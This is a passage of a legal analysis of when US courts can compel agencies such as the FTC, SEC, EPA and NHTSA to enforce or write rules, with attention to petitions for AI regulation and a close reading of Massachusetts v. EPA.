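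EPIC argued that the FTC had to enforce its order against Google because, under the FTC Act, a company that violates an order "shall forfeit and pay" a civil penalty. In EPIC v. FTC, the federal district court in Washington read those words as describing what a violator owes and found nothing in them that required the FTC to sue. It dismissed the case without deciding whether Google had violated the order, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed less than two weeks later. The Supreme Court had read similar words the same way in Heckler, where the drug law provided that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined.

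The FTC often ends its cases with consent orders. Under EPIC v. FTC, if an AI company breaks a promise it made in one, a consumer group cannot make the FTC enforce the order.

Marc Rotenberg, who ran EPIC in 2012, later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the center filed a complaint asking the FTC to investigate OpenAI, halt further commercial releases of the model and require independent assessments. By July the press was reporting that the FTC had opened an investigation, which covered OpenAI's data security and ChatGPT's false statements about people. The complaint may have contributed to that. People file complaints even though they cannot sue over a refusal, because a complaint may prompt an investigation.

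If the FTC had refused to investigate, the center would almost certainly have had no case. The FTC decides whether a proceeding would serve the public interest before it issues a complaint, and the provision for seeking an injunction uses the word "may." The center also could not have relied on the FTC's public statements that existing law applies to AI. The prisoners in Heckler relied on a policy statement in which the FDA described itself as "obligated" to investigate certain drug uses, but the U.S. Supreme Court found that the statement was too vague to help them and was attached to a rule the FDA had never adopted.

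The center's complaint also asked the FTC to start a rulemaking on baseline standards for generative AI. That was the only request whose refusal a court could have reviewed, but it was one item in a long document about a single company. Filing it as a separate petition would have been safer, because the FTC could not then have treated it as part of an enforcement complaint.

### Demands that an agency run a program better

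Some advocates want an agency to improve its supervision of AI generally, without asking for a particular rule or case. Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance, a unanimous 2004 Supreme Court decision, makes it very difficult to sue an agency for failing to make such general improvements.

Congress had instructed the Interior Department to keep certain federal lands suitable for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups argued that the department was letting off-road vehicles damage such land in Utah. They sued under section 706(1) of the APA, which lets a court compel action "unlawfully withheld," and asked for an order keeping the vehicles out.

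The Court held that a claim of this kind can succeed only if the agency failed to take a discrete action it was legally required to take. A discrete action is a specific step, such as issuing a rule, an order or a license. Complying with a broad goal does not count, because a judge who enforced it would be supervising the agency's daily work. An action is legally required only if the law mandates that specific step. The Interior Department had a duty to protect the land, but Congress had left it to choose how, and no statute required it to ban vehicles.

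Most demands about AI would fail one or both of these tests. Congress "empowered and directed" the FTC to prevent unfair practices, but a court could not turn that into an order to supervise frontier developers properly, because the order would not specify what the FTC had to do. A demand that the FTC require all developers to test for dangerous capabilities would be discrete, but it would still fail because no statute requires the FTC to take that step.

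Congress can change this by requiring a specific step. The pending bill on AI-generated campaign content would do so for the FEC. If it passed, a court could order the FEC to issue the rule, but the FEC would still decide any details Congress had left open. Another pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain AI developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

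Without a specific duty of this kind, the only way to challenge an agency's failure to regulate is to petition for a rule, the law professor Sidney Shapiro writes in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law* (2019). A court can then act, he explains, if the agency denies the petition without a legally adequate justification. A petition also gives the petitioner a separate claim if the agency does not respond.

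### Petitions for a rule

The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, established in its own case law that it could review the denial of a rulemaking petition in WWHT v. FCC (1981). Companies that broadcast scrambled pay television had asked the Federal Communications Commission to make cable systems carry their signals, and the Commission had declined to start a rulemaking. In finding the refusal reviewable, the court noted that the APA gives people a right to petition and requires an agency to state its grounds for a denial. But the court said it would overturn such a refusal only in "the rarest and most compelling of circumstances," and it upheld the Commission's decision.

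Heckler, decided four years after WWHT, did not involve discretion over rulemaking. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in a footnote that the prisoners had asked only for enforcement. Without that distinction, Heckler could have undone WWHT, since an agency that refuses to write a rule is also declining to act.

In American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that Heckler's presumption did not apply when the Agriculture Department refused the association's request to tighten its rules against "soring," in which trainers injure a show horse's legs so that it steps higher. Agencies turn down rulemaking petitions less often than they turn down individual cases, and the refusals more often depend on a question of law. The APA also requires a public explanation, which gives the court something to review. The Supreme Court adopted this distinction in Massachusetts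 v. EPA.

The distinction is open to criticism because some of Heckler's reasoning applies to rules too. An agency that declines to write a rule also has to weigh its resources and priorities, and it coerces nobody. Sunstein and Vermeule see a tension between the two Supreme Court decisions, according to The Regulatory Review. Probably the best argument for treating rules differently is that an agency receives far fewer petitions than it makes enforcement decisions, so explaining every denial of a petition takes much less work than explaining every decision not to enforce.

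Some requests fall between enforcement and rulemaking. In Natural Resources Defense Council v. FDA (2014), environmental groups wanted the FDA to begin proceedings to withdraw its approval of certain animal drugs. The Second Circuit ruled for the FDA. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Administrative Law Recent Case*, the court reviewed the refusal, although it seemed at first glance to apply Heckler's presumption against review. Someone who asks an agency to revoke its approval of an AI medical device or an aircraft's software should expect the same uncertainty about whether a court will review a refusal.

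The wording of a petition can affect which category it falls into. A petition about AI should identify a class of companies and a requirement that would apply to all of them in future. If it mostly describes one developer's misconduct, the agency can answer that it has decided not to bring a case. The petitioner should also include the evidence in the petition because, as Shapiro points out, the court's record will otherwise contain little more than the agency's denial. Courts usually accept a plausible reason for a denial, so the petitioner's best argument is often that the agency failed to address some of that evidence.

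A petitioner's rights also depend on the underlying statute. The Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from the APA sections that contain the right to petition and the duty to explain a denial. Anyone can ask the Commerce Department for a rule under that Act, but it would be much harder to force the department to answer.

### Withdrawn and stalled proposals

An agency that drops a proposal has usually already published its reasons for acting and collected comments on them. In Williams Natural Gas v. FERC (1989), the D.C. Circuit distinguished an agency's refusal to begin a rulemaking from its decision to end one after compiling a substantial record. Shapiro explains that the court thought the record gave it enough evidence to judge whether ending the rulemaking was arbitrary. Withdrawing a proposal can therefore be easier to challenge than denying a petition.

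#### The SEC's predictive-analytics proposal

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew its 2023 predictive-analytics proposal in June 2025, in the same notice as 13 others.

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) contains almost no explanation. In it the SEC says it does not intend to issue final rules on the proposals and would start with a new proposal if it returned to any of the subjects. It does not discuss the conflicts of interest it described two years earlier or the comments it received.

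The closest thing to a reason is SEC chairman Paul Atkins's testimony to Congress nine days before the withdrawal. He promised a return to "regular order," with longer comment periods and more attention to how regulatory burdens build up, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers*. That might explain why the SEC wanted to start again on some of the 14 proposals, but not why this one was a bad idea. A court would also be reluctant to treat a chairman's testimony as the Commission's own reasons.

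The withdrawal looks vulnerable under State Farm, which requires a connection between the evidence and the decision, because the SEC did not try to make one. But the SEC would have good replies. The proposal never became law, so withdrawing it changed nobody's obligations, and no statute required the SEC to finish it. A court that ruled against the SEC would probably require only an explanation, and the SEC could then withdraw the proposal again with a longer notice.

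Timing is another problem, because the securities laws generally give a challenger 60 days to take a final SEC order to a court of appeals. If a court treated the withdrawal as an order, that period ended in August 2025. An investor group that still wants the rule would do better to file a new petition and attach the SEC's 2023 analysis as evidence. A denial would be a new decision, and the SEC would have to give at least brief grounds for it.

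#### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required developers to file quarterly the reports called for by Executive Order 14110. According to the Federal Register (2024), companies would also have reported their plans for the next six months. Their red-team results would have covered whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether it could copy itself.

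The proposal covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). It also covered clusters of networked computers capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The bureau had already collected similar information once, through a mandatory survey in January 2024, and the rule would have made the reporting continuous.

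The comment period closed in October 2024. Three months later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The department apparently never finalized the rule or published a withdrawal, so it has given no reason for stopping.

The revocation of the 2023 order explains why the department lost interest in the rule, but it did not by itself remove the department's power to issue it. According to the Federal Register, the bureau's authority to collect the information came from the Defense Production Act through an older delegation, Executive Order 13603. The revocation ended the instruction to use that authority but left the delegation in place. If the department claimed that the revocation had taken away its power, a court would have good reason to doubt that claim, at least while the Act's authority lasted.

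The question seems unlikely to reach a court, though. The department has made no final decision that a court could review, and no statute requires it to issue the rule, so a claim to compel one would fail under Norton. The words "in his discretion" in section 705 also strengthen the argument that the law commits the whole matter to the executive branch. Challengers could at least attack the SEC's bare notice of withdrawal. An agency that simply stops work on a proposal gives them less to challenge and may never have to explain itself.

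### Statutes that give petitioners more

A few statutes replace the APA's vague duty to answer with a deadline, and sometimes with closer review.

#### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone can petition the EPA for a rule on a dangerous chemical. The EPA has 90 days to grant or deny the petition and must publish its reasons for a denial. If it denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue in federal district court.

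The court then considers the petition "de novo," deciding the question for itself without deferring to the EPA. The petitioner must prove that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. If the petitioner succeeds, the court orders the EPA to begin the process of regulating.

The statute also says that the court may let the EPA defer action if the risk is smaller than others the agency is already addressing and the agency lacks the resources to address this one too. Agencies make the same argument about priorities when they deny ordinary petitions, and courts usually accept it. Under this statute, however, the EPA has to persuade a judge, who also decides how long it may wait.

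Food and Water Watch v. EPA shows how strong this procedure is and how slow it can be. In 2016 Food & Water Watch and other opponents of fluoridation petitioned the EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water, mainly because of studies linking fluoride to lower IQ in children. The EPA denied the petition, and they sued. Judge Edward Chen held a trial in 2020, then paused the case to await more research, including a review by the National Toxicology Program. He held a second trial in 2024 and found that September that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per liter, the level recommended in the United States, presented an unreasonable risk. He ordered the EPA to respond but let it choose how.

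A petitioner limited to APA review could hardly have won on this evidence. Under the APA, Judge Chen would have asked whether the EPA's reasons for the denial were rational given the record it had at the time. Under section 21, he heard expert witnesses and reached his own conclusion about the science.

The Ninth Circuit vacated Judge Chen's decision on May 21, 2026. Its ruling, attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), rests on the principle that the parties, not the judge, decide what evidence to present. Both sides had agreed not to use the National Toxicology Program's review at the first trial, and both had later asked Judge Chen to decide the case on that trial's record. The appeals court held that he had abused his discretion by insisting on the new evidence, and sent the case back for him to rule on the first trial's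 record alone.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether fluoridation is dangerous, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes. The ruling also sets no precedent. The judges allowed evidence from the first trial that went beyond the 2016 petition, because both sides had introduced some, but they left open whether section 21 permits this in other cases. If a later court limits petitioners to the evidence in their petition, the fresh trial will help them much less, since new research often appears while a case is pending.

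Judge Chen also has to reconsider whether the petitioners had standing to sue. Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling That Typical Levels of Drinking Water* reports that the EPA had argued that their only relevant witness on standing drank water that contained fluoride naturally, so a ban on adding it would not help her. In August 2026, almost ten years after the petition, the petitioners had won a trial but still had no rule, and they asked for an extension until October 19 to seek Supreme Court review.

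Section 21 covers only chemicals, so it offers little help against AI itself, but it shows what Congress could do if it wanted courts to review an agency's refusals on AI more closely.

#### The vehicle-safety law

The vehicle-safety law gives petitioners less than section 21, but it is more useful for AI because it covers automated driving. Anyone can petition NHTSA for a new safety standard or a proceeding to decide whether a vehicle has a defect. NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny the petition and must publish its reasons for a denial in the Federal Register. The law does not provide for a fresh trial, and a missed deadline does not automatically count as a denial.

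The deadline is not reliable. NHTSA took more than a year to deny a 2019 petition claiming that Tesla cars could accelerate without the driver intending it. In its published reasons, the agency concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The petitioner and the public could therefore see what evidence NHTSA had found persuasive, which they could not have done if the agency had simply ignored a complaint.

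The two kinds of petition also differ in whether a court can review their denial. In Center for Auto Safety v. Dole (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review NHTSA's refusal to reopen a defect investigation into Ford cars that could slip out of park. It treated the refusal as an enforcement decision under Heckler, even though the law required the agency to publish its reasons. A petition for a safety standard asks for a rule, so a court can review its denial. Someone worried about an automated driving system could therefore file both, using the defect petition to seek a recall of cars already on the road and the petition for a standard to be able to challenge a denial in court.

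## What Massachusetts v. EPA requires of an agency that waits

A court reviewing an agency's refusal to write a rule must decide which reasons for refusing are lawful. The leading case on that question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Court held, five to four, that the EPA had acted unlawfully when it declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, because its reasons for waiting had too little to do with the question Congress had told it to answer. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends beyond the Clean Air Act, and so about how much it helps someone who petitions for a rule on AI.

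### The petition and the refusal

In October 1999, 19 private organizations, including Greenpeace and Public Citizen, asked the EPA to regulate carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. They relied on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA Administrator to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles after judging that it contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare."

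The petitioners had strong support in the EPA's own statements. In 1998 the agency's general counsel had concluded that it could regulate carbon dioxide, and his successor repeated that view to Congress two weeks before the petition arrived. The petitioners also argued that the EPA had in effect already found the danger, since its website and other documents described the harm climate change could do. If that was right, the agency had to regulate.

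The EPA took 15 months to ask for public comments and received about 50,000, most of them short emails supporting the petition. Meanwhile, the White House asked the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the National Academy of Sciences, to identify what scientists did and did not know about climate change. The council's 2001 report began by stating that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activity and causing temperatures to rise. It also cautioned that nobody could "unequivocally" establish a causal link between the gases and the climate changes of the twentieth century.

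In September 2003, under a new administration, the EPA denied the petition and published the denial in the Federal Register.

The EPA's first reason for declining was that it had no power to act. A new general counsel had withdrawn the 1998 opinion. Congress had considered binding limits on greenhouse gases several times without enacting them, and the EPA argued that rules on climate change would have even greater economic and political effects than the tobacco rules the Supreme Court had struck down in 2000. It added that the only practical way to cut carbon dioxide from cars was to improve their fuel economy, a job Congress had given to the Department of Transportation.

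The second ground was that the EPA would not regulate "at this time" even if it could. It gave four main reasons:

- Scientific uncertainty. The EPA listed gaps in what scientists understood about aerosols, natural variation and the climate's sensitivity. If it regulated now, it would have to make technical judgments before the government's new research program had produced results.
- Voluntary programs. More than 40 companies had joined one EPA program in which they set their own targets for cutting emissions, and the President had set a national goal for reducing emissions per dollar of economic output.
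- Piecemeal regulation. Cars were one source among many, and the EPA thought a sensible scheme would consider all the significant sources together.
- Foreign policy. Limits adopted by the United States alone might weaken its efforts to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions. The EPA compared this with early American controls on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which growing emissions elsewhere had more than offset.

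The EPA also rejected the claim that it had already found a danger, arguing that only the Administrator could make that finding, and only after taking public comments. No one disputed in the Supreme Court that the Administrator had made no such finding. An official's speech or an agency web page about the dangers of AI is therefore useful evidence for someone who wants a rule, but it is unlikely to trigger a statutory duty.

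### Three opinions in the D.C. Circuit

In 2005 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the EPA, but only one judge in the majority defended the agency's reasons. The three opinions appear in FindLaw's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, et al., Petitioners v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent*.

Judge Randolph assumed that the EPA had the power to regulate and asked only whether it had properly declined to do so. He relied on Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in gasoline and recognized that a decision about danger involves policy as well as science. Randolph took this to mean that the Administrator could weigh the kinds of policy considerations that Congress weighs when deciding whether to legislate. On that view, the EPA could rely on all four of its reasons.

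Judge Sentelle thought none of the challengers had standing. Because the other two judges were willing to decide the case, he joined Randolph's judgment as the outcome closest to the dismissal he wanted.

Judge Tatel dissented, and the Supreme Court later reached much the same conclusion. He pointed out that the policy judgments in Ethyl had all concerned how much risk counts as a danger, not whether regulation was a good idea. In his view, the Administrator could weigh conflicting evidence, decide whether a modest risk of modest harm amounted to endangerment, and wait if there was substantial evidence that the decision needed more research. He did not think diplomacy or a preference for voluntary programs could justify waiting.

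Tatel also gave an example of lawful waiting, from a 1990 case about acid rain in Canada. Under another section of the Clean Air Act, if the EPA found that American pollution was endangering a foreign country, it had to notify the governors of the states the pollution came from. The EPA did not yet know which states those were, so the D.C. Circuit agreed that a finding would have been "pointless" and let the agency postpone it. The EPA's reason was acceptable because it concerned a step the statute required. An agency that could not yet tell which AI developers were creating a risk might have a similar excuse, but only if its statute required it to act against particular developers.

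### The Supreme Court's answers

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, found that Massachusetts had standing and rejected the EPA's claim that it lacked power. The Clean Air Act defines "air pollutant" to include "any" physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, and carbon dioxide plainly fits. Later bills that failed did not change the meaning of a law that an earlier Congress had passed.

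Stevens gave two reasons why the tobacco case was different. Treating tobacco as a drug would have required a ban, whereas the EPA would only limit emissions and would have to allow time for the necessary technology. Congress had also passed tobacco laws while the FDA repeatedly denied having authority over tobacco, but the EPA had never denied its authority over greenhouse gases before this dispute.

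The Court also held that the Transportation Department's responsibility for fuel economy did not excuse the EPA from protecting public health, because two agencies can have overlapping duties and still avoid inconsistency. An agency that refuses to act on AI because another agency also has some authority over it should expect the same answer. The Court treated the Act's broad wording as deliberate, since Congress had wanted a law that would not become obsolete as science and circumstances changed. That argument suits any old statute applied to new technology such as AI, though the major questions doctrine has since made it less reliable as support for very ambitious rules.

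The Court then considered the EPA's reasons for waiting:

- The voluntary programs had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. They did not justify a refusal to decide that question either.
- The objection to piecemeal regulation failed for the same reason. When it discussed standing, the Court also observed that agencies usually work on very large problems a step at a time.
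- Foreign policy was no excuse, because the President's broad authority in foreign affairs does not include refusing to carry out domestic laws. Congress had also given the job of climate diplomacy to the State Department, and the EPA had not shown that it had consulted that department before refusing.
- Scientific uncertainty could justify waiting only if it was "so profound" that the EPA could not make a reasoned judgment, and in that case the EPA had to say so. A preference for not regulating because some doubt remained was irrelevant.

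The EPA lost in the U.S. Supreme Court because the statute required it to judge whether emissions from cars contribute to a danger, and it had instead explained why limiting those emissions would be poor climate policy. The Court did not judge whether the EPA's policies were wise, saying it had neither the expertise nor the authority to do so.

### The argument step by step

The majority's reasoning on the second ground runs as follows:

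1. Under section 202(a)(1), the duty to regulate depends on a judgment about whether emissions from new vehicles contribute to pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public.
2. If the Administrator judges that they do, the EPA must regulate. If the Administrator judges that they do not, it need not.
3. The EPA may also decline to make the judgment, but only with a "reasonable explanation" of why it cannot or will not do so.
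4. Once the EPA has answered a petition, its reasons must conform to the statute. An explanation for not judging the danger must therefore have some bearing on the danger.
5. Scientific doubt does bear on it, but justifies waiting only when the doubt makes a reasoned judgment impossible.
6. The EPA did not claim that it was unable to judge, and its other reasons did not bear on the danger. The refusal was therefore arbitrary.

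The Court set a high bar for an agency that cites uncertainty as a reason to wait, and the Act's wording explains much of this. Until 1977, the section covered pollution "which endangers" the public. Congress then changed this to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated" to do so, because it approved of the Ethyl decision, which had allowed the EPA to act before it was certain of harm. Under this wording, a lack of unequivocal proof does not settle whether pollution meets the standard.

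The majority did much less to defend its claim that reasons for postponing the judgment must come from the statute. The best defense is probably that an agency that disliked regulating could otherwise avoid its duty by never making the judgment that would require it to regulate, and the word "shall" would have no effect. Tatel had similarly written that the EPA could not escape Congress's directive by declining, for unrelated policy reasons, to evaluate the danger.

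### Justice Scalia's reply

Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that any judgment the Administrator makes must be about the danger. But he found nothing in the Act about when the Administrator must make that judgment or what reasons justify delaying it. He argued that Congress says so when it wants a private request to force a decision, as in a job-training law that required the Secretary of Labor to decide within 120 days of a complaint whether a grant recipient had misused funds.

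Scalia thought that without such an instruction, an agency could consider whatever agencies normally consider before entering a new field, including the effect on foreign policy and on the government's other programs. He was willing to assume, though, that an Administrator with "no reasonable basis" for deferring must decide at once. He therefore differed from the majority mainly over what counts as a reasonable basis.

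Scalia also argued that the EPA had met the majority's own test. He quoted the agency's discussion of the scientific uncertainties at length and wrote that he could not conceive what else the Court wanted the EPA to say. The majority replied that the EPA had concluded only that standards would not be "effective or appropriate" at the time, which is a view about regulation, not a claim that the agency could not judge the danger.

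The majority is more persuasive on this second argument. As Tatel had noted, the policy sections of the EPA's denial never mention the statutory test for endangerment. If the agency had added a sentence saying that the evidence did not allow a judgment, it would have had to defend that claim against the National Research Council's report, which it had itself called objective and independent. The EPA had also agreed with the President that "we must address" climate change, and Tatel doubted that it could credibly claim to need more research before judging endangerment. An agency that claims profound uncertainty about AI takes on the same burden, because a challenger can compare that claim with the agency's own reports and warnings.

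Scalia's first argument is stronger, since the Act sets no timetable for the judgment. But in practice, if an agency may postpone a mandatory duty for almost any sensible policy reason, the public can do little except sue over unreasonable delay, and courts are reluctant to find delay unreasonable. Scalia also argued that the Court should have deferred under Chevron to the EPA's view that it could postpone the judgment for policy reasons. That part of his argument no longer holds, because Loper Bright overruled Chevron.

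### A broad and a narrow reading

The broad reading of the case starts from the majority's statement that an agency's "reasons for action or inaction must conform to the authorizing statute." If that applies to every agency that answers a petition, an agency can never refuse to make a rule for a reason that has no basis in its statute, even if the statute says only that it "may" regulate. A refusal that relied only on the President's preferences would be unlawful unless Congress had made those preferences relevant.

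On the narrow reading, the result depended on features of the Clean Air Act. A factual judgment triggered the duty to regulate, the threshold for that judgment was low, and the Act had its own provision for judicial review. Much in the opinion supports this reading. The Court based its test on "the clear terms of the Clean Air Act." It described review of refusals to make rules as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential," and it recognized agencies' broad discretion over how to use limited staff and money. It also accepted that the EPA had significant latitude over the timing of its regulations.

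The Court did not decide whether the EPA had to make a finding when the case went back, or whether policy concerns could affect what the agency did after a finding. It also did not have to decide whether a lack of staff or money to study greenhouse gases would have been a good reason for not making a finding, because the EPA had not argued that. The phrase "cannot or will not" leaves some room for such a reason, because an agency that "will not" make a judgment may still be able to. Scalia, however, thought the majority had in practice reduced the acceptable reasons to profound scientific uncertainty.

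A court applying a differently worded statute is more likely to adopt the narrow reading. A challenger can still argue for the broad reading, because it fits State Farm's rule that an agency may not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider.

### The scholarly dispute over "not now"

In *The Law of "Not Now"* (2014), Sunstein and Vermeule defend wide agency discretion over timing. An agency cannot do everything at once, so it has to rank its tasks. They argue that it may do so by its own view of what matters most and when, unless Congress has indicated otherwise. This freedom ends when Congress has set a deadline or when waiting becomes a way to evade the statute.

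With Sunstein and Vermeule's limit on evasion, one can accept the result in Massachusetts v. EPA without adopting the broad reading. In denying the petition, the EPA wrote that it would not have to regulate cars even if it formally found greenhouse gases dangerous. That comes close to rejecting the duty itself, and the EPA's lawyer largely abandoned the position before the D.C. Circuit. Under Sunstein and Vermeule's approach, the agency would have had a much better defense if it had accepted the duty and explained that other pollutants were killing more people.

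*Massachusetts v. EPA: From Politics to Expertise* (2007), by Jody Freeman and Adrian Vermeule, reads the decision as an attempt to protect expert judgment from political pressure, including from the White House. This reading explains why the majority would have accepted real scientific doubt as a reason to wait, but not the President's preference for voluntary programs. It also fits the Court's remark that if the Clean Air Act kept the EPA from pursuing the President's other priorities, Congress had designed it that way.

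Freeman and Vermeule's reading depends on separating expertise from politics, which is hard to do in a judgment about danger. Scientists can estimate the probability of a harm, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, and even Tatel accepted that this is partly a policy choice. The separation would be harder for advanced AI, because experts also disagree widely about the probabilities. A court could require an agency to address the evidence on loss of control, but it could not expect that evidence alone to settle whether the risk is acceptable. Justice Rehnquist's partial dissent in State Farm also weighs against their reading, because it accepted a change of administration as a reason for an agency to reconsider its regulations.

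Sharon Jacobs defends agency prudence more directly in *The Administrative State's Passive Virtues* (2014). She borrows the phrase "passive virtues" from the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel, who thought courts were often wise to put off deciding controversial cases until they had to. Jacobs argues that agencies can also have good reasons to hold back, for example when a rule would provoke a political backlash that hindered their other work.

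With AI, for example, the FTC might fear that a court would strike down a sweeping rule on frontier models and narrow the agency's powers for years. It might also prefer to see whether Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. These reasons are sensible, but an agency has reasons not to state them openly. Admitting that it fears a backlash makes it look weak, and under a statute like the Clean Air Act the admission could lose the case. Since courts judge only the reasons an agency gives, strict review may encourage an agency to present a prudential motive as scientific doubt. Jacobs's argument therefore works better as advice to agencies than as a defense in court, at least when the statute requires action once a danger exists.

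In his 2019 article on rulemaking inaction, Shapiro makes the opposite objection, that courts give too much weight to an agency's priorities and too little to what the public loses while it waits. The objection is especially strong when the harm is serious and hard to reverse. An agency can easily document its workload, but people may not know that a rule would have protected them. A court could require the agency to compare its safety programs and state what harm it expects from the delay, while leaving the choice of priorities to the agency. This would address the usual objection to Shapiro's view, which is that judges cannot sensibly compare the programs themselves because they see only the case in front of them.

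Massachusetts v. EPA did not settle this disagreement, because the majority never weighed the EPA's other priorities against the harm from climate change. It held that Congress had decided that a finding of danger must lead to regulation. A petitioner who wants to use the case against an agency that is waiting to regulate AI therefore needs to know whether Congress made a similar decision in the relevant statute.

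### Which AI statutes have the same structure

The table compares the structure of the Clean Air Act with that of the statutes most likely to support a rule on AI. It also includes the toxic-substances law because its structure is very similar to the Clean Air Act's.

| Statute | Does a finding require the agency to act? | Could the agency give reasons like the EPA's? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Yes, if the EPA finds that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Mostly not, but the Act covers only chemicals |
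| Export Control Reform Act | Yes, if a review identifies a technology as essential to national security | Foreign policy is relevant, and courts can rarely review the decision |
| Motor Vehicle Safety Act, defects | Yes, if NHTSA formally decides that a vehicle has a safety defect | Not to deny that a defect exists, but courts probably won't review a refusal to investigate |
| Motor Vehicle Safety Act, standards | No finding requires a particular standard | Yes, if they relate to safety or practicability |
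| FTC Act, section 5 (cases) | Only if the FTC also thinks a case would be in the public interest | Yes, as part of the public interest |
| FTC Act, section 18 (rules) | No | Probably, if they relate to the practice or to the FTC's resources |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | No | Yes for voluntary standards, which the Act can require the agency to rely on |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | No | Yes, because the power is discretionary |

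No statute that could support a rule on AI itself has all three of a mandatory duty, a trigger based on danger, and ordinary judicial review. The export-control law comes closest in its wording but is largely exempt from APA review. The vehicle-safety law has a similar structure for defects, because once NHTSA formally decides that a defect exists, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the problem. But courts probably cannot review a refusal to investigate, as in Center for Auto Safety v. Dole.

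The same reason for declining to regulate can also be lawful under one statute and unlawful under another. The EPA could not rely on voluntary programs, because they had no bearing on whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can rely on a voluntary standard for household robots, because Congress made such standards relevant. It would still have to show that the standard met the Act's conditions, since merely mentioning that a standard exists would repeat the EPA's mistake.

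The choice between the broad and narrow readings matters most for petitions to the FTC. Suppose the agency refused to write a rule requiring accurate statements about AI safety tests, and its only reason was that the President wanted American companies to lead in AI. On the broad reading, the refusal would probably fail, because national leadership in a technology is not part of the test for an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC might save the refusal by showing how the rule would harm consumers or competition, which the test for unfairness does cover. On the narrow reading, the words "may prescribe" leave the FTC free to decide whether a rule is worth making, and a court would be more likely to accept a short policy explanation.

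Congress could strengthen petitioners' position by modeling an AI law on the Clean Air Act. The law would require an agency to regulate any class of AI models that, in its judgment, "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger the public. The agency could not then refuse a petition by citing voluntary commitments or competition with China. It would have to decide whether the models endanger the public or explain why the evidence did not yet allow it to decide.

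## Judging each reason for waiting

Congress has not passed an AI law of that kind, so an agency can give more reasons for denying a petition today. The most likely are its workload, gaps in the evidence, the companies' own safety efforts, bills pending in Congress and the President's policy. Whether a court accepts any of these depends on which factors the statute makes relevant and what facts the agency can offer.

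### Limited resources and other priorities

An agency's workload is usually its safest reason for waiting. Massachusetts v. EPA left open whether a lack of staff or money could excuse an agency from judging a danger, and seven years later the D.C. Circuit decided that it could.

In June 2010, WildEarth Guardians and other environmental groups asked the EPA to list coal mines as a category of polluter under the Clean Air Act, which would have obliged the agency to set standards for them. They argued that the mines produced 10.5 percent of the country's methane. The EPA refused almost three years later, without saying whether the emissions were dangerous. It wrote that its air-quality office had lost staff and that the office's budget had fallen 12 percent in real terms since 2006. The office had 45 national rules to write or review by September 2014 and was facing challenges to 15 others.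 The EPA also preferred to start with the largest sources of greenhouse gases. Transportation and electricity produced more than 60 percent of US emissions in 2011, while coal mines produced about 1 percent.

WildEarth Guardians argued that the EPA was repeating its mistake of 2003, when it explained why it preferred not to regulate but did not judge the danger. Senior Judge Edwards (2014), in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected the comparison because the EPA had not denied its power over coal mines and might still regulate them, so its decision was "about timing." He also reasoned that putting the largest sources first served the statute's purpose, since moving staff from them to coal mines might have increased total emissions.

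Edwards also relied on the statute's wording. It tells the EPA to revise its list of polluters "from time to time" and to add a category when "in his judgment" the Administrator finds a danger. But the section on cars contains both phrases, so the wording alone cannot explain why the EPA won this time. A better explanation is that the EPA had shown it was regulating something worse first.

An agency that wants the same result on AI needs the same kind of facts. If the FTC refused to write a rule on AI safety claims because it was busy, it would do well to name the work its staff was doing and explain why that work protected consumers more. The EPA's comparison of 60 percent with 1 percent was crude, since tons of gas don't directly measure harm to people, but it showed the judges that the agency had ranked its tasks by something relevant to the statute. The comparison also partly addresses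 Shapiro's complaint that courts overlook what the public loses while an agency waits.

The comparison could help an agency less on AI. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a single rule could cover most of them, and the agency could not easily dismiss them as a minor source of the risk. A petitioner can also weaken the agency's argument by asking for something that takes few resources, such as a short disclosure rule. Part of the EPA's shortage came from automatic budget cuts that its leaders had not chosen. Edwards did not have to consider an agency whose own leaders had chosen to shrink it, and a challenger could fairly argue that such an agency should not benefit from the resulting shortage.

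#### Refusing a quick rule because a better one is coming

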